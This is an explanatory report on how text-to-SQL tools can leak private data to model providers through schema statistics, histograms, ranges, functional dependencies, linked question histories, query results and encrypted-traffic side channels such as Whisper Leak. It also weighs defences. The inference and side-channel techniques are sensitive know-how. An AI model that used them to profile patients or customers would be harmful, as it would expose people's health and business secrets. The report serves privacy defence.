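The table sorts the items by whether one person's row can change them, for a slightly enlarged version of the hospital's database.

| Item | Does it depend on the rows? | Example of a leak |
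|---|---|---|
| Data types and keys | No | The type of `treatment` is a fixed list, which includes a drug the hospital is secretly trialling |
| Counter behind an automatic patient number | Yes | The next number is 150,001, so the hospital has registered about 150,000 patients |
| Comments | If the writer had looked at them | "Status wrong for pid 40211, ask Dr Osei" |
| Default values | If the writer had looked at them | `insurer` defaults to the company that covers most patients |
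| Lists of allowed values | If a tool or person compiled them from the rows | A rare disease is on the list because one patient has it |
| Partition names | Often | `admissions_ebola` appears on the day of the first case |
| Minimum and maximum | Yes | The highest age is 109, and the town has one resident of that age |
| Most common values | Yes | `hiv_status` has the value 1 in 100 per cent of rows |
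| Histograms | Yes | The boundaries between groups in `name` are real patients' names |
| Sample values | Yes | The sample for `diagnosis` includes one that only one patient has |

Types and keys are the safest, because a designer normally settles them before any patient arrives. They can still reveal facts about the hospital, as names can. The counter is easy to overlook because some database programs, including MySQL, print it as part of a table's definition. PostgreSQL's export program more sensibly puts counters and column statistics in the "data" section, along with the rows, and omits the statistics unless the user asks for them.

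A list of allowed values may or may not disclose data. A list of diagnosis codes that the hospital copies from an international classification reveals nothing about its patients, but one that a tool compiles by querying the column for its values discloses every diagnosis that at least one patient has. The two lists may look much the same in a prompt, so a reviewer has to find out how the tool gets its list.

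Databases split large tables into pieces called partitions, for example by month or by ward. Some systems create a new partition automatically when the first row with a new value arrives, and the partition's name then shows that such a row exists. A monthly partition called `admissions_2026_11` reveals almost nothing, but one named after a disease or a client could reveal a lot.

Metadata that depends on the rows varies greatly in how much harm it could do. The number of patients is probably in the hospital's annual report anyway, but metadata showing that `hiv_status` is 1 in every row reveals the HIV status of anyone known to be a patient.

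### Warnings from database companies

Snowflake, a cloud database company, warns customers that they are responsible for keeping personal, sensitive, export-controlled and other regulated data out of metadata fields, except for the personal details in user accounts. These fields include the names of tables and other objects, comments on them, and definitions such as those of views, which are saved queries. Snowflake may process these fields outside the region the customer chose for its data, and Snowflake's contract classes them as "Usage Data".

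A view definition can contain confidential data. An analyst preparing a study might save a view of a hospital's HIV patients that leaves out two who objected to taking part. The definition would include a condition such as `pid NOT IN (40211, 40377)`, which puts the two patient numbers in a metadata field. A tool that describes views as well as tables could send those numbers to the model provider.

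Snowflake's warning mainly concerns what people type, but software can also copy values out of the rows automatically. Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, has a command that clones a database without its rows, so that a customer can send the clone to someone who will diagnose a slow query. Microsoft warns in *Understanding data security in cloned databases created using DBCC CLONEDATABASE* that the clone still exposes user data through its column statistics and its record of past queries. Microsoft added options to leave both out for businesses, such as those in healthcare and finance, that may be unable to share any user data with developers, vendors or support teams. It also offers a script that deletes the statistics for chosen columns, and demonstrates it on a column of credit card numbers.

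To build a histogram, SQL Server divides a column's values into steps, and the upper bound of each step is a value from the column, according to Microsoft's reference page *sys.dm_db_stats_histogram*. A histogram of card numbers therefore contains card numbers. Much like a model provider, an outside support team with a cloned database receives a detailed description of the tables but none of the rows.

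### PostgreSQL's planner statistics

PostgreSQL keeps similar statistics, and they are worth a closer look because a tool can find them ready-made in the database's catalogue.

They exist to make queries fast. Suppose a query asks for the patients with `hiv_status = 1`. If there are few of them, the quickest method is to look them up in an index. If nearly every patient qualifies, it is quicker to read the whole table. The part of the database that chooses, the planner, needs a rough idea of the answer before it starts. A command called ANALYZE therefore samples the rows from time to time and stores a summary of each column. PostgreSQL's *pg_stats* lists what the summary contains, including:

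- the fraction of entries that are empty
- an estimate of the number of distinct values
- the most common values, with the frequency of each
- histogram bounds, which are values that cut the rest of the column into groups of roughly equal size.

For `hiv_status`, the summary might record that 98.8 per cent of entries are 0 and 1.2 per cent are 1. These figures describe the hospital's patients as a group and would hardly harm any of them.

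For `name`, the same procedure produces mostly histogram bounds, because few patients share a full name and there may be no common values to list. With the default settings, the bounds are about a hundred real names, taken at even intervals from the alphabetical list. Anyone who sees one of these names learns that a person of that name is a patient. If a table has fewer than a hundred rows, as a small clinic's might, the bounds can include every name in it.

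PostgreSQL's *pg_statistic* warns against making the table that holds these summaries public, because "even statistical information about a table's contents might be considered sensitive", and gives the minimum and maximum of a salary column as an example. Ordinary users see only a filtered version, which covers the tables they have permission to read. The documentation calls this version safe for everyone to query, which is reasonable inside the database because a person who can read the rows learns nothing more from a summary of them.

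The filter doesn't stop a text-to-SQL tool from sending the summary to a model provider. The tool often connects through an account that can read the tables, because it has to run the doctor's queries. That account passes the permission check, so PostgreSQL returns the summary and has no way to check whether the tool then copies it into a prompt and where it sends it.

Even within the database, the filter has failed more than once. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713* (2025) describes a flaw that let users read sampled data from behind views they could not access and from rows that a security policy was supposed to hide. The exposed statistics included histograms and lists of most common values. The flaw affected every supported version of PostgreSQL until the fixes of 14 August 2025. Repairs in 2017 and 2019 were meant to prevent this kind of leak but left a gap.

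The flaw had a severity score of only 3.1 out of 10 and had nothing to do with language models. A hospital that has installed the update can disregard it. It is relevant here because the developers treated access to a column's statistics as access to the column's data, and issued a security fix when the statistics reached the wrong person. A vendor that sends the same statistics to another company and calls them metadata is applying a much looser standard.

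### Ranges and the people at the ends of them

In *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) measured what a column's minimum and maximum can reveal, though these seem the least sensitive of these statistics. They studied synthetic data, which is artificial rows that a program generates to resemble real ones, so that an organisation can share them in place of the originals. The better programs add random noise as they learn from the real rows, to satisfy differential privacy. But first they have to sort each numerical column into bins, using its lowest and highest values. Many popular programs read these values from the real rows without adding noise.

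Ganev and colleagues tested whether this allows membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record is in a dataset:

1. They took the Wine dataset, which has 11 chemical measurements for each of 4,898 wines, and picked the wine that differed most from the others. It had values of 289 and 440 in two columns where the next highest were 146.5 and 366.5.
2. They trained 200 generators on data that included this wine and 200 on data without it. Security researchers call these shadow models, because an attacker trains them to learn what difference one record makes.
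3. Each generator produced an artificial dataset, and the researchers computed the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of every column in it.
4. They trained a classifier on half of the results to tell whether the wine had been included, then tested it on the other half.

When the generators took their ranges directly from the rows, the classifier was nearly perfect for both types of generator and all four binning methods, even though the later steps satisfied differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$. If the unusual wine was in the data, the range extended to 440, and some artificial wines could land near the top of it. Otherwise, no artificial wine could exceed 366.5. The noise in the later steps didn't help because the range had already revealed whether the unusual wine was in the data.

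With ranges supplied from outside or estimated with differential privacy, the classifier did no better than random guessing in all but one of the combinations tested.

This was deliberately a worst case. Ganev and colleagues also tried a record far from the others but still inside their range, and the attack stayed close to chance at every level of noise, even with almost none. So a range mainly endangers the people whose values set its limits, such as the oldest patient, the best-paid employee or the most recent admission. That is at most two people per column, but it could be up to 100 in a table with 50 numerical columns.

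A provider that receives a range in a prompt has an easier task than the attacker in this experiment, who had to infer it from artificial rows. If the prompt gives an age range of 0 to 109, the provider doesn't need a classifier, but it does need background knowledge, such as a newspaper article about the town's only 109-year-old. It also has to assume that the figure is correct, although extreme values in real databases are quite often typing errors.

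Both protections from the experiment would work for prompts. The simpler one is to supply a range that nobody took from the data, such as 0 to 120 for age. Ganev and colleagues prefer this where a trustworthy source exists, such as the published codebook of a census. In their experiment, however, they took the range from the full dataset, including the unusual wine. This was fine there because the range was the same whether or not a generator had seen that wine. A hospital that did the same with its patients' ages would disclose the maximum age it wanted to hide.

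The other protection is to estimate the range with noise. The method divides the number line into bins that double in width, counts the values in each bin, adds noise to the counts, and sets the range from the outermost bins whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. A bin holding a lone extreme value will usually fall below the threshold, so the range is much the same with or without that person. In a companion study, *The Importance of Being Discrete*, Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) found that this method lowered the attack's success from 100 per cent to about 50, which is chance, and made the artificial data about 4 per cent less useful on average. Nobody seems to have measured how much it affects text-to-SQL. The effect is probably small, since a model rarely needs the exact maximum of a column to write a correct query.

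### Why lucky guesses are a poor measure

*Will Sharing Metadata Leak Privacy?* (Zhan and Hai, 2024) reaches a more reassuring conclusion, at least about one type of metadata. It considers two organisations, such as a bank and an online shop, that hold different facts about the same people and want to train a model together without exchanging rows. They exchange metadata first, and the study examines whether one party could use the other's metadata to rebuild the other's table.

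They were particularly interested in functional dependencies, which are rules that one column determines another, so that any two rows with the same value in the first column also have the same value in the second. If everyone with the same job title earns the same salary, job title determines salary, which database designers write as `job_title → salary`. Such rules help a model write correct SQL, and the system by Wang and colleagues searches the rows for them and uses them in its descriptions.

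In Zhan and Hai's attack, the curious party knows which values a column can take and fills in an invented table at random. They count a leak wherever an invented value equals the real value in the same row. For a column with $|D|$ possible values in a table of $N$ rows, the expected number of matches is

$$N \times \frac{1}{|D|}.$$

Their test data was 132 heart-scan records. For a column with three possible values, blind guessing should match $132 / 3 = 44$ rows, and it did. When they made the guesses obey the known functional dependencies, 44.08 rows matched. The count also barely changed for two other columns, going from 44 to 43.95 and from 33 to 32.8. They concluded that organisations can share dependencies without extra loss of privacy.

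Knowing the rule doesn't change the expected number of correct guesses. Suppose job title determines which of three pay bands a person is in. Someone who knows this rule but none of the pay bands has to guess a band for each title. Each employee's band is still guessed correctly with probability one third, so the expected total is still 44. The rule only means that the guesses for employees with the same title, such as nurses, are all right or all wrong.

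But the 44 matches were not much of a leak. Anyone who filled in the column at random would get about 44 entries right, yet they would learn nothing about any patient because they could not tell those entries from the 88 wrong ones. Under Zhan and Hai's criterion, a column leaks whenever the expected number of matches is at least one. Nearly every column of categories would fail this test, because the expected number reaches one as soon as the table has as many rows as the column has possible values.

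Counting matches can also miss a serious leak. If a prompt discloses the chief executive's exact salary as the maximum of a column, that adds at most one match out of 132, which a researcher would attribute to chance. The important measure is how much the observer learns about a particular person.

Zhan and Hai describe the dependencies as no worse than blind guessing. Their evidence supports this for strict functional dependencies but is mixed for the looser rules they also tested. They compare each result with blind guessing, which corrects for most of the luck. One looser rule, which limits how many values of one column can go with each value of another, raised the matches from 44 to 56. Chance alone would typically move a single round of guessing by about five. Another rule says that one column never falls as another rises. It cut the average squared error of the guesses from 114 to 17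 in one numerical column, although the error grew in some other columns.

### One known salary

The study's larger gap is that its attacker starts with no real values. In practice, observers usually know a few. They may have seen a salary in a job advertisement or a court case, or heard a colleague mention theirs.

Suppose the hospital has 132 employees, 11 in each of 12 job titles, and three equally likely pay bands. The observer knows everyone's title from a staff directory. The table shows how many employees' pay bands the observer can expect to guess correctly, with and without the rule that job title determines pay.

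| Pay bands already known | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 44 |
| One person's | 44.7 | 51.3 |
| One person's in each title | 52 | 132 |

The top row shows Zhan and Hai's experiment, where the rule adds nothing. In the next row, the observer learns one nurse's pay and can use the rule to work out the pay of the other ten. In the bottom row, the rule increases the number of known facts from 12 to 132. The additional answers also differ in quality, because the observer knows which ones are right.

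In *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in databases that hide certain entries from certain users. In their example, a lecturer named Bobby hides his hourly pay, but under the rules of the data, all faculty earn the same. Anyone who can see that his colleague Carrie earns $200 an hour therefore knows what Bobby earns. Under another rule, staff in California cannot earn more than faculty there, so Danny, a staff member, earns at most $200 an hour. This doesn't reveal Danny's exact pay, but it rules out many possibilities, which Pappachan and colleagues also count as a leak.

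Another small test used an artificial dataset of addresses and taxes, with 14 columns and 10 known rules. After the entries for people's home state were blanked out, HoloClean, a program that repairs incomplete data, restored the correct state every time. The column chosen for the test was an easy target because it had many rules attached to it. HoloClean also had access to the rest of the table, which a model provider in a metadata-only design does not.

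The two studies agree on the narrow point. Pappachan and colleagues note that when every entry is hidden, the rules reveal nothing further about any of them. A dependency lets the provider infer more only from facts it already has, which may come from public sources or from other messages sent by the same customer.

Many dependencies are also no secret. Anyone could guess that a public hospital pays its nurses on a fixed scale, so a prompt that confirms it reveals little. The risk comes from dependencies that a program discovers in the rows. If all patients from the same village happen to have the same HIV status, a program searching for patterns may report that `village → hiv_status`. No designer would have written down that rule, and anyone who knows it and one patient's status can infer the status of every other patient from that village.

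Whether a discovered rule appears at all also depends on the rows. If the hospital pays a single nurse above the scale, `job_title → salary` no longer holds and drops out of the description. If the rule disappears from one week's prompts to the next, the provider can guess that somebody has become an exception. A rule that a designer declared in advance and the database enforces doesn't have this problem.

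### Describing an empty copy

A fairly simple way to keep all computed metadata out of prompts is to let the tool read its descriptions from a copy of the database that has no rows. Whatever the tool computes from the copy, such as a maximum, a histogram or a set of sample values, comes out blank. The hospital would still run the finished queries on the real database.

Existing database tools can leave this metadata out. PostgreSQL's export program has a schema-only option that omits rows and counters, and another option that drops comments. SQL Server can produce the same kind of copy if the customer uses the options that exclude statistics and past queries. A default SQL Server clone includes the statistics, so it would be the wrong choice.

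Someone still has to read the default values, view definitions, fixed lists and partition names that remain in the export, because any of them may contain something that a person or a program took from the rows. This would take a few minutes for the hospital's three tables. It is substantial work for a company with thousands of tables, though the company need only repeat it when the structure changes.

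The model also loses some useful information, part of which the hospital can replace by hand. It can state that in `hiv_status` 0 means negative and 1 means positive, that ages run from 0 to 120, and that diagnoses follow a published list of codes. None of this depends on who the patients are. Free-text columns are harder. If the database stores the hospital's name as "NY Hosp.", a model that wasn't given the stored values will write `'New York Hospital'`, and the query will run without an error and return a count of zero.

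## What questions and query history reveal

Using an empty copy of the database keeps patient data out of the schema description, but a doctor's question can still contain it. If a doctor asks which drugs Daniel Reyes received for HIV during his November admission, the provider has his name, his diagnosis and the month of his admission before any query runs.

The phrasing of a question affects what it reveals. If the doctor asks whether Reyes is HIV-positive, the provider learns only that he is probably a patient and that someone had a reason to check. The question about his drugs presupposes the diagnosis, so it reveals that too. Doctors sometimes mistype names or misremember charts, but what such a question presupposes is usually true.

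Follow-up questions can also disclose query results. A doctor who sees a count of 37 on the screen may next ask how many of the 37 HIV admissions in October were under 18. That question sends the provider the count that the tool had withheld.

Literals, such as a patient's name, are the easiest part of a question to protect because the SQL hardly depends on them. The query about Reyes differs from the same query about any other patient only in the quoted name. The tool can ask for the name in a separate box, send the model a question about "patient X", and put the real name into the finished query on the hospital's own system. The provider then never receives the name, as long as every name is caught before the question is sent, which is harder when software has to find them automatically.

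Some descriptions identify a person without naming them, such as "the senator who came in on Tuesday". A question with no literals can still show what the hospital is doing. If a manager asks how one surgeon's infection rate compares with the others', the provider can tell that the hospital may be investigating a surgeon, even if the prompt uses "surgeon X" instead of a name.

### How ordinary questions add up

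Suppose that in one week, a manufacturer's HR staff ask how many employees at each site have less than two years' service, what severance pay would cost in each department, and which site leases end next year. None of these questions includes anyone's name, and each has a routine explanation. Auditors, for instance, ask about severance costs every year.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observer should change its mind on seeing them. Let $L$ mean that the company is planning layoffs, $\bar{L}$ that it is not, and $Q$ that its staff asked these three questions. Then

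$$\frac{P(L \mid Q)}{P(\bar{L} \mid Q)} = \frac{P(Q \mid L)}{P(Q \mid \bar{L})} \times \frac{P(L)}{P(\bar{L})}.$$

The last fraction is the odds before the observer saw any questions. If 2 per cent of such companies are planning layoffs at any given time, the odds are 2 to 98. The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, says how much more often companies that are planning layoffs ask these questions. If it is 20, the odds become 40 to 98, and the probability is

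$$\frac{0.02 \times 20}{0.02 \times 20 + 0.98} \approx 0.29.$$

The same calculation can be done with 1,000 companies, 20 of which are planning layoffs. If all 20 ask the three questions, and so do 49 of the other 980 (one in twenty), then 69 companies ask them. Of those 69, 20 are planning layoffs, or 29 per cent.

An observer who accused all 69 would be wrong about seven times in ten. Still, the probability has risen from one in fifty to more than one in four, and a rival that wants to recruit the company's engineers or a trader in its shares can act on that without being certain.

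Most of that increase comes from seeing the questions together. If the three contribute equally, a company planning layoffs is only about 2.7 times as likely as other companies to ask any one of them, since $2.7^3$ is roughly 20.

| Questions the observer can link | Combined ratio | Probability of layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% |
| One | 2.7 | 5% |
| Two | 7.4 | 13% |
| Three | 20 | 29% |

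An observer who can't tell that the questions came from the same company has only three separate suspicions, each with a probability of 5 per cent. Linking the questions therefore usually matters more than any single question, unless that question contains a literal value.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the questions are independent given whether the company is planning layoffs. A bank loan might require answers to all three, in which case the second and third would add very little evidence. The figure of 20 is also invented, but a provider with thousands of business customers could estimate the real one by comparing old prompts with later news of layoffs.

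### What links the questions

The account is the simplest way for a provider to link a customer's questions, because a tool normally sends its prompts with a key that the provider issued to the paying customer. The provider can also use timing, since questions that arrive a minute apart probably belong to the same piece of work. A follow-up such as "now split that by site" makes no sense alone, so the tool may have to send the earlier questions again with it.

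Text-to-SQL prompts can be linked to each other in a way that web searches cannot, because each prompt contains part of the schema. Two prompts with the same forty unusual column names almost certainly come from the same organisation, so opening a new account every week would do little to stop the provider from linking a company's prompts.

Searches linked by an account number can identify a user even when the name is removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL put a file of its users' web searches on its research site. World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) counts 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts over three months. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number but used the same number for all of that user's searches. TeachPrivacy quotes the New York Times article that traced user No. 4417749. Her searches included landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia,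 several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in one housing development. If AOL had given every search a new random number, these would have looked like searches by several unrelated people.

AOL conceded that searches can themselves contain identifying information, according to Internet News' *AOL Leaked Search Queries*. Database questions can too, because they contain literals, and they can be linked to each other because they arrive under a fixed account. But AOL user No. 4417749 was searching about her own life, including her fingers and her dog, while a doctor who asks a database about HIV drugs all day is probably not a patient. A history of database questions mostly profiles the organisation, and the individuals it exposes are the people named in the questions. AOL also released its file publicly, while prompts ordinarily stay with the provider.

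A closer parallel is the record of who reads what on EDGAR, the US financial regulator's public database of company filings. Flugum, Lee and Souther (2023), in *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner*, used its access logs to look for leaks of activist investors' plans. An activist who passed 5 per cent ownership of a company had ten days to disclose it. During that interval the researchers looked for other investment firms whose internet address:

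- opened the target company's filings after ignoring that company for the previous 50 days
- did the same for at least two campaigns by the same activist.

These firms seemed to know only one activist's plans. Such an address had a 0.10 per cent chance of opening filings on any other activist's target during the equivalent period. When the researchers repeated the search with dates a year earlier, they found far fewer suspects. They could not establish how the firms knew, and they allow that some may be good at spotting the signs of a campaign.

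The logs recorded only addresses, times and the filings each address opened, not questions, yet they pointed to an arrangement neither side had announced. Flugum and colleagues started from campaigns that had since become public. Predicting the next one would be harder, although they also found that sudden interest from a suspect address predicted a coming disclosure better than a control group of downloads did.

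Professional users also have steady habits. *IQ from IP*, another study of the EDGAR logs, found that an institution that downloaded an insider-trading filing on a company in one quarter was 41.3 percentage points more likely to download one on the same company in the next. Such regular habits would probably help an observer recognise a customer who had changed accounts.

### Records of use without the questions

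In 2013 Bloomberg, which sells financial terminals to banks and also runs a news service, admitted that its reporters could see how clients used the terminals. According to Lincoln Daily News (2013), reporters could see clients' log-in histories, the categories of functions they used, individual users' most frequent commands over the past week, and their help desk inquiries. Bloomberg said reporters never saw data on particular securities, positions or trades (Fortune, *Wall Street traders are freaked by Bloomberg message leak*, 2013).

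The practice came to light when a Bloomberg reporter in Hong Kong asked Goldman Sachs whether one of its partners still worked there and mentioned that the person had not logged on for some time (Carrier Management, 2013). Goldman complained, and Bloomberg cut off the reporters' access. In The New York Times' *Bloomberg Admits Terminal Snooping* (2013), more than half a dozen former employees said that Bloomberg had trained reporters to use the function. A spokesman replied that reporters "would not have been trained to improperly use any client data". Traders seem to have known already, as one told Fortune that colleagues got calls from Bloomberg reporters the second they logged in.

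Database tools carry a similar risk, because a supplier's own staff may use its records in ways customers never agreed to. A model provider also holds more than the reporters saw, because it receives the questions themselves. But each banker had a personal log-in, so a reporter could follow one individual. Many database tools send everything under a single company key, so a gap in the record would rarely show that a particular person had left.

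Telephone records show how much a pattern of use can reveal. In a study published in 2016, Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford used a phone app to collect call and text logs from more than 800 volunteers. The logs covered more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). They recorded numbers, times and lengths, but not the content of calls or texts. From one volunteer's calls to a cardiologist, a local drugstore and the hotline for a heart-monitoring device, the researchers inferred that the volunteer had an irregular heartbeat. Another volunteer's calls to a gun dealer and a manufacturer's support line suggested that the volunteer owned a semiautomatic rifle.

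*MetaPhone the sensitivity of telephone metadata* (Mutchler, 2014), an earlier report on 546 of the participants, explains the method. The researchers looked up 33,688 numbers in public business directories and found names for 18 per cent. They then guessed that each person belonged to the religion whose organisations they called most, which was right for 11 of the 15 people they could check. They confirmed the heart condition and the rifle from public sources, but left three other inferences unconfirmed because they thought the subjects too delicate to raise. The report therefore shows that revealing patterns exist, but not how often such guesses are right.

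A provider can read a series of database questions in the same way, without a directory, because the table names show what each question is about. The comparison is limited, though, because people's phone calls, like their AOL searches, are about their own lives. The Stanford estimate that investigators could reach some 25,000 people within two calls of one suspect also has no real counterpart here, since prompts do not connect one customer to another.

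### What language models make of a history

The people who studied these older records had to do much of the interpretation themselves, but a language model can now do it for every customer at little expense.

The most relevant test is *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), which gave a research agent, a model that looks things up over several steps, 1,001 chains of questions that drew on a company's private documents and the public web. A second model saw only the agent's web searches, in order, and tried to work out the company's secrets. In one case the agent searched four times for how MediConn had shortened its consultations, and the last search included the figure 15 per cent. The second model correctly concluded that a new knowledge system had cut consultation time by 15 per cent, a fact from MediConn's internal files.

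Overall, the searches of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, gave away at least part of a private fact in 34 per cent of the test chains. Gurung and colleagues then tried several protections on the same model:

| Protection | Chains solved | Chains that leaked a private fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| An instruction not to leak | 44.5% | 25.5% |
| Removing names that appeared in the private documents | 48.8% | 11.6% |
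| Removing every name | 42.5% | 3.8% |
| Training the model to solve the task without leaking | 58.1% | 6.5% |

This is good evidence for removing literals before they are sent out. The narrower filter, which removed only names that appeared in the company files the agent had read, cut the leaks by two thirds without reducing accuracy. The trained model learned to do something similar, naming the company in 17 per cent of its searches, down from 43 per cent before training.

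Hiding what the company was trying to find out was harder, and the measured recovery rate depends on which model is used to test it. On the same 100 chains, the observer recovered the agent's research question 51 per cent of the time when StepFun-3.5-Flash both guessed the question and marked the guesses, and 96 per cent of the time when Claude Opus 4.7 did both. Opus may be better at guessing or more generous in marking. Even with the trained model, the rate measured using Opus was 76 per cent.

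Gurung and colleagues used fictitious companies and designed the tasks so that each search depended on the previous answer, which makes leaks more likely. Database users build on earlier answers less often, though the doctor who typed in the 37 admissions did. A search engine's operator also has to guess the context of a query, whereas a model provider receives the schema with every question.

Chat histories can also reveal traits of the person typing. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated things like their age, gender or religion, then asked an open model to infer such traits from the rest. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first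 5 per cent of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender. The filter seems to have targeted statements about the user and left place names in, which would have made country easier to guess.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It classified half of the women as men, largely because it associated technical subjects with men, and it did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A wrong profile can also harm the person it describes, who has no way to correct it.

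Some conversations reveal much more. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one conversation. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes software that draws conclusions about a user's identity, habits, relationships and goals from up to 100 of their recent ChatGPT conversations, using no more than four messages from each.

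Questions to a hospital database contain much less information about the person asking them. Inferences about goals are the most likely to still be possible, because an organisation's questions depend on what it is trying to do.

### Watching encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper between the hospital and the provider cannot read the prompts but may still learn their subject. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes an attack that exploits the way chat services stream their replies. A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Encryption scrambles the token but adds only a fixed amount to its length, so the packet sizes reflect the token lengths. The gaps between packets show how long the model took to generate each token.

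The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora.
2. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets in the replies of 28 models.
3. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations, and tested them on wordings that the classifiers had not met.

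For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent on a measure that combines missed conversations with false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The researchers then projected how an eavesdropper would do on a network with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. Also for 17 models, the eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the money laundering conversations without any false alarms.

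That projection is much less certain than it looks. The published figures imply a test with about 2,300 background conversations. A single false alarm in that test would be a rate of about four in every 10,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught half of the targets would raise roughly eight false alarms for each target caught. Precision would be about 10 per cent, the same as for several models in the study. A test of this size can therefore show no false alarms even if there would be many in practice. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise caution about the projection.

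The study also tested three defences. Adding random text to each packet lowered the attack's score for one model from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, and OpenAI and Microsoft have since adopted this method. Injecting fake packets had a similar effect but doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most models.

The study didn't test SQL. An eavesdropper would have to train a classifier to tell a query about `planned_redundancies` from one about stock levels, probably without knowing the company's schema. Unlike a chat service, a database tool also has an easy defence in requesting the whole reply at once, since users don't need to watch the SQL appear word by word. The eavesdropper then sees only the reply's total size and the delay.

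Repeating the schema in every prompt may also expose it through response times. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work on services that store the beginnings of recent prompts to process them faster next time. Another customer can send a guess and time the reply, and a fast reply suggests that someone recently sent the same text. Such a service would store a schema that appears at the top of every prompt, but the attacker would have to guess how the schema begins and share the store with the victim.

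Running the model locally removes the traffic to the provider, but an agent that consults websites creates new traffic. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that visit 70 to 140 sites for each request. The researchers recovered over 73 per cent of the content of users' prompts, by their own measure of similarity, from the names of the sites and the timing of the visits. A local text-to-SQL tool that contacts only the hospital's database does not create this web traffic.

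### Hiding one question among others

Sending decoy questions can make a query history less informative. In the layoffs example, the company could ask the same three questions in half of the weeks when it is not planning layoffs. If every company did this, the observer would see the questions from 52.5 per cent of the companies not planning layoffs, instead of 5 per cent. The likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 1.9, and the probability of layoffs from 29 per cent to just under 4 per cent.

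A company has to start sending decoy prompts before it has anything to hide, because starting when it begins planning would itself be a signal. The decoys must also look like real work, with plausible follow-ups. Jeong and colleagues tested decoy prompts along with ways of limiting which sites an agent visits, and these defences made their attack 29 per cent less effective on average. That would be a modest benefit for a company with a serious secret.

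*PromptPET* (2026) puts the decoy inside the prompt. If a user asks about a therapist, the software replaces that word with a blank and asks the model to answer the question twice, once for a therapist and once for a dentist. It then discards the answer about the dentist. This is a poor choice for patients' names, since the model doesn't need them and a plain blank hides them completely. A decoy name could also attach a false diagnosis to a real person. The method makes more sense for words the model has to understand, such as "HIV", which it must match to a column. The software should then use the same decoys each time. If one prompt mentions HIV and asthma and the next mentions HIV and gout, the provider can tell that the doctor is asking about HIV.

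A company can also send many users' questions through one account. This hides which employee asked what, unless the tool adds the user's name to the request, and a single company key already provides it. It does not hide the company's plans, because all the layoff questions still arrive from the same account. If a vendor mixes several companies' questions behind its own account, the provider can still separate them by schema, and the vendor may see everyone's questions too. Gurung and colleagues did not test searches mixed across users, so their results do not show how much mixing would help.

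Private information retrieval offers a much stronger guarantee for a narrower task. It lets someone fetch a database record without the database's owner learning which one. One version uses two servers that hold identical copies and do not communicate with each other. To get record 3 from a list of numbers, the user picks a random set of records, say 1 and 4, and asks the first server for their sum. The user then asks the second server for the sum of records 1, 3 and 4, and subtracts the first sum to get record 3. If the random set already contains record 3, the user leaves it out of the second request instead and subtracts the second sum from the first. Each server receives a random set that is equally likely whichever record the user wants, so neither request alone reveals which one it is.

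This works because the servers only have to add up the records listed in each request, and the request doesn't have to reveal what the user is looking for. A language model, however, has to process a question's meaning to turn it into SQL, so the provider must receive the question in a form the model can read. In a metadata-only design, the records are also on the hospital's own system, so there is no outside owner to hide the lookup from. The technique would suit a hospital that wants to look up an entry in another company's drug database without revealing which drug.

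## What query results, error messages and generated code send back

Many text-to-SQL tools send the provider a second message after the query has run, and this one can contain values from the rows.

Tools send this output back because the model often has more work to do. If the query failed, the model needs the error message to repair it. If the query worked, the tool may have the model put the result into a sentence, draw a chart or choose what to look up next. A model that receives the output of its code can correct its mistakes, but that output comes from the data, as Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot point out in *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026).

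Feedback improves the queries. When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write each query in a single attempt, 83.2 per cent ran without an error. All of them ran when the team used its full system, which checks and revises each query. The difference probably overstates what a tool would lose today by withholding feedback, because GPT-4o-mini is an old model and the full system also planned each query in more detail.

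### Five routes back to the provider

Data reaches the provider most directly through query results. If the doctor's query returns 37 and the tool sends that number to the model to write a sentence about it, the provider learns the count, or the patients' names if the doctor asked for a list. Yuan and colleagues state that outside models cannot see query results, but one of their published prompts is for having a panel of models judge the finished summary. In their worked example, the summary lists five document titles taken from the rows. The panel used models from three companies, so a summary about patients would have gone to three providers.

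Even an empty result can disclose information. The same system treats "no rows" as an error for the models to fix. If the query searched for an HIV admission under the name Daniel Reyes, the provider learns from "no rows" that the hospital has no such record.

An agent often looks at the data before it writes a query, and the values it samples also go to the model provider. *Agentao* (2026) describes a typical run in which an agent lists the tables, reads a small sample or a summary of the schema, and then writes its SQL. At the hospital, it might fetch a few values of `Hospital.name`, find "NY Hosp." and avoid a false count of zero. The same step on `Patients.name` would fetch patients' names. Because the model picks the column during the run, nobody can review the samples in advance.

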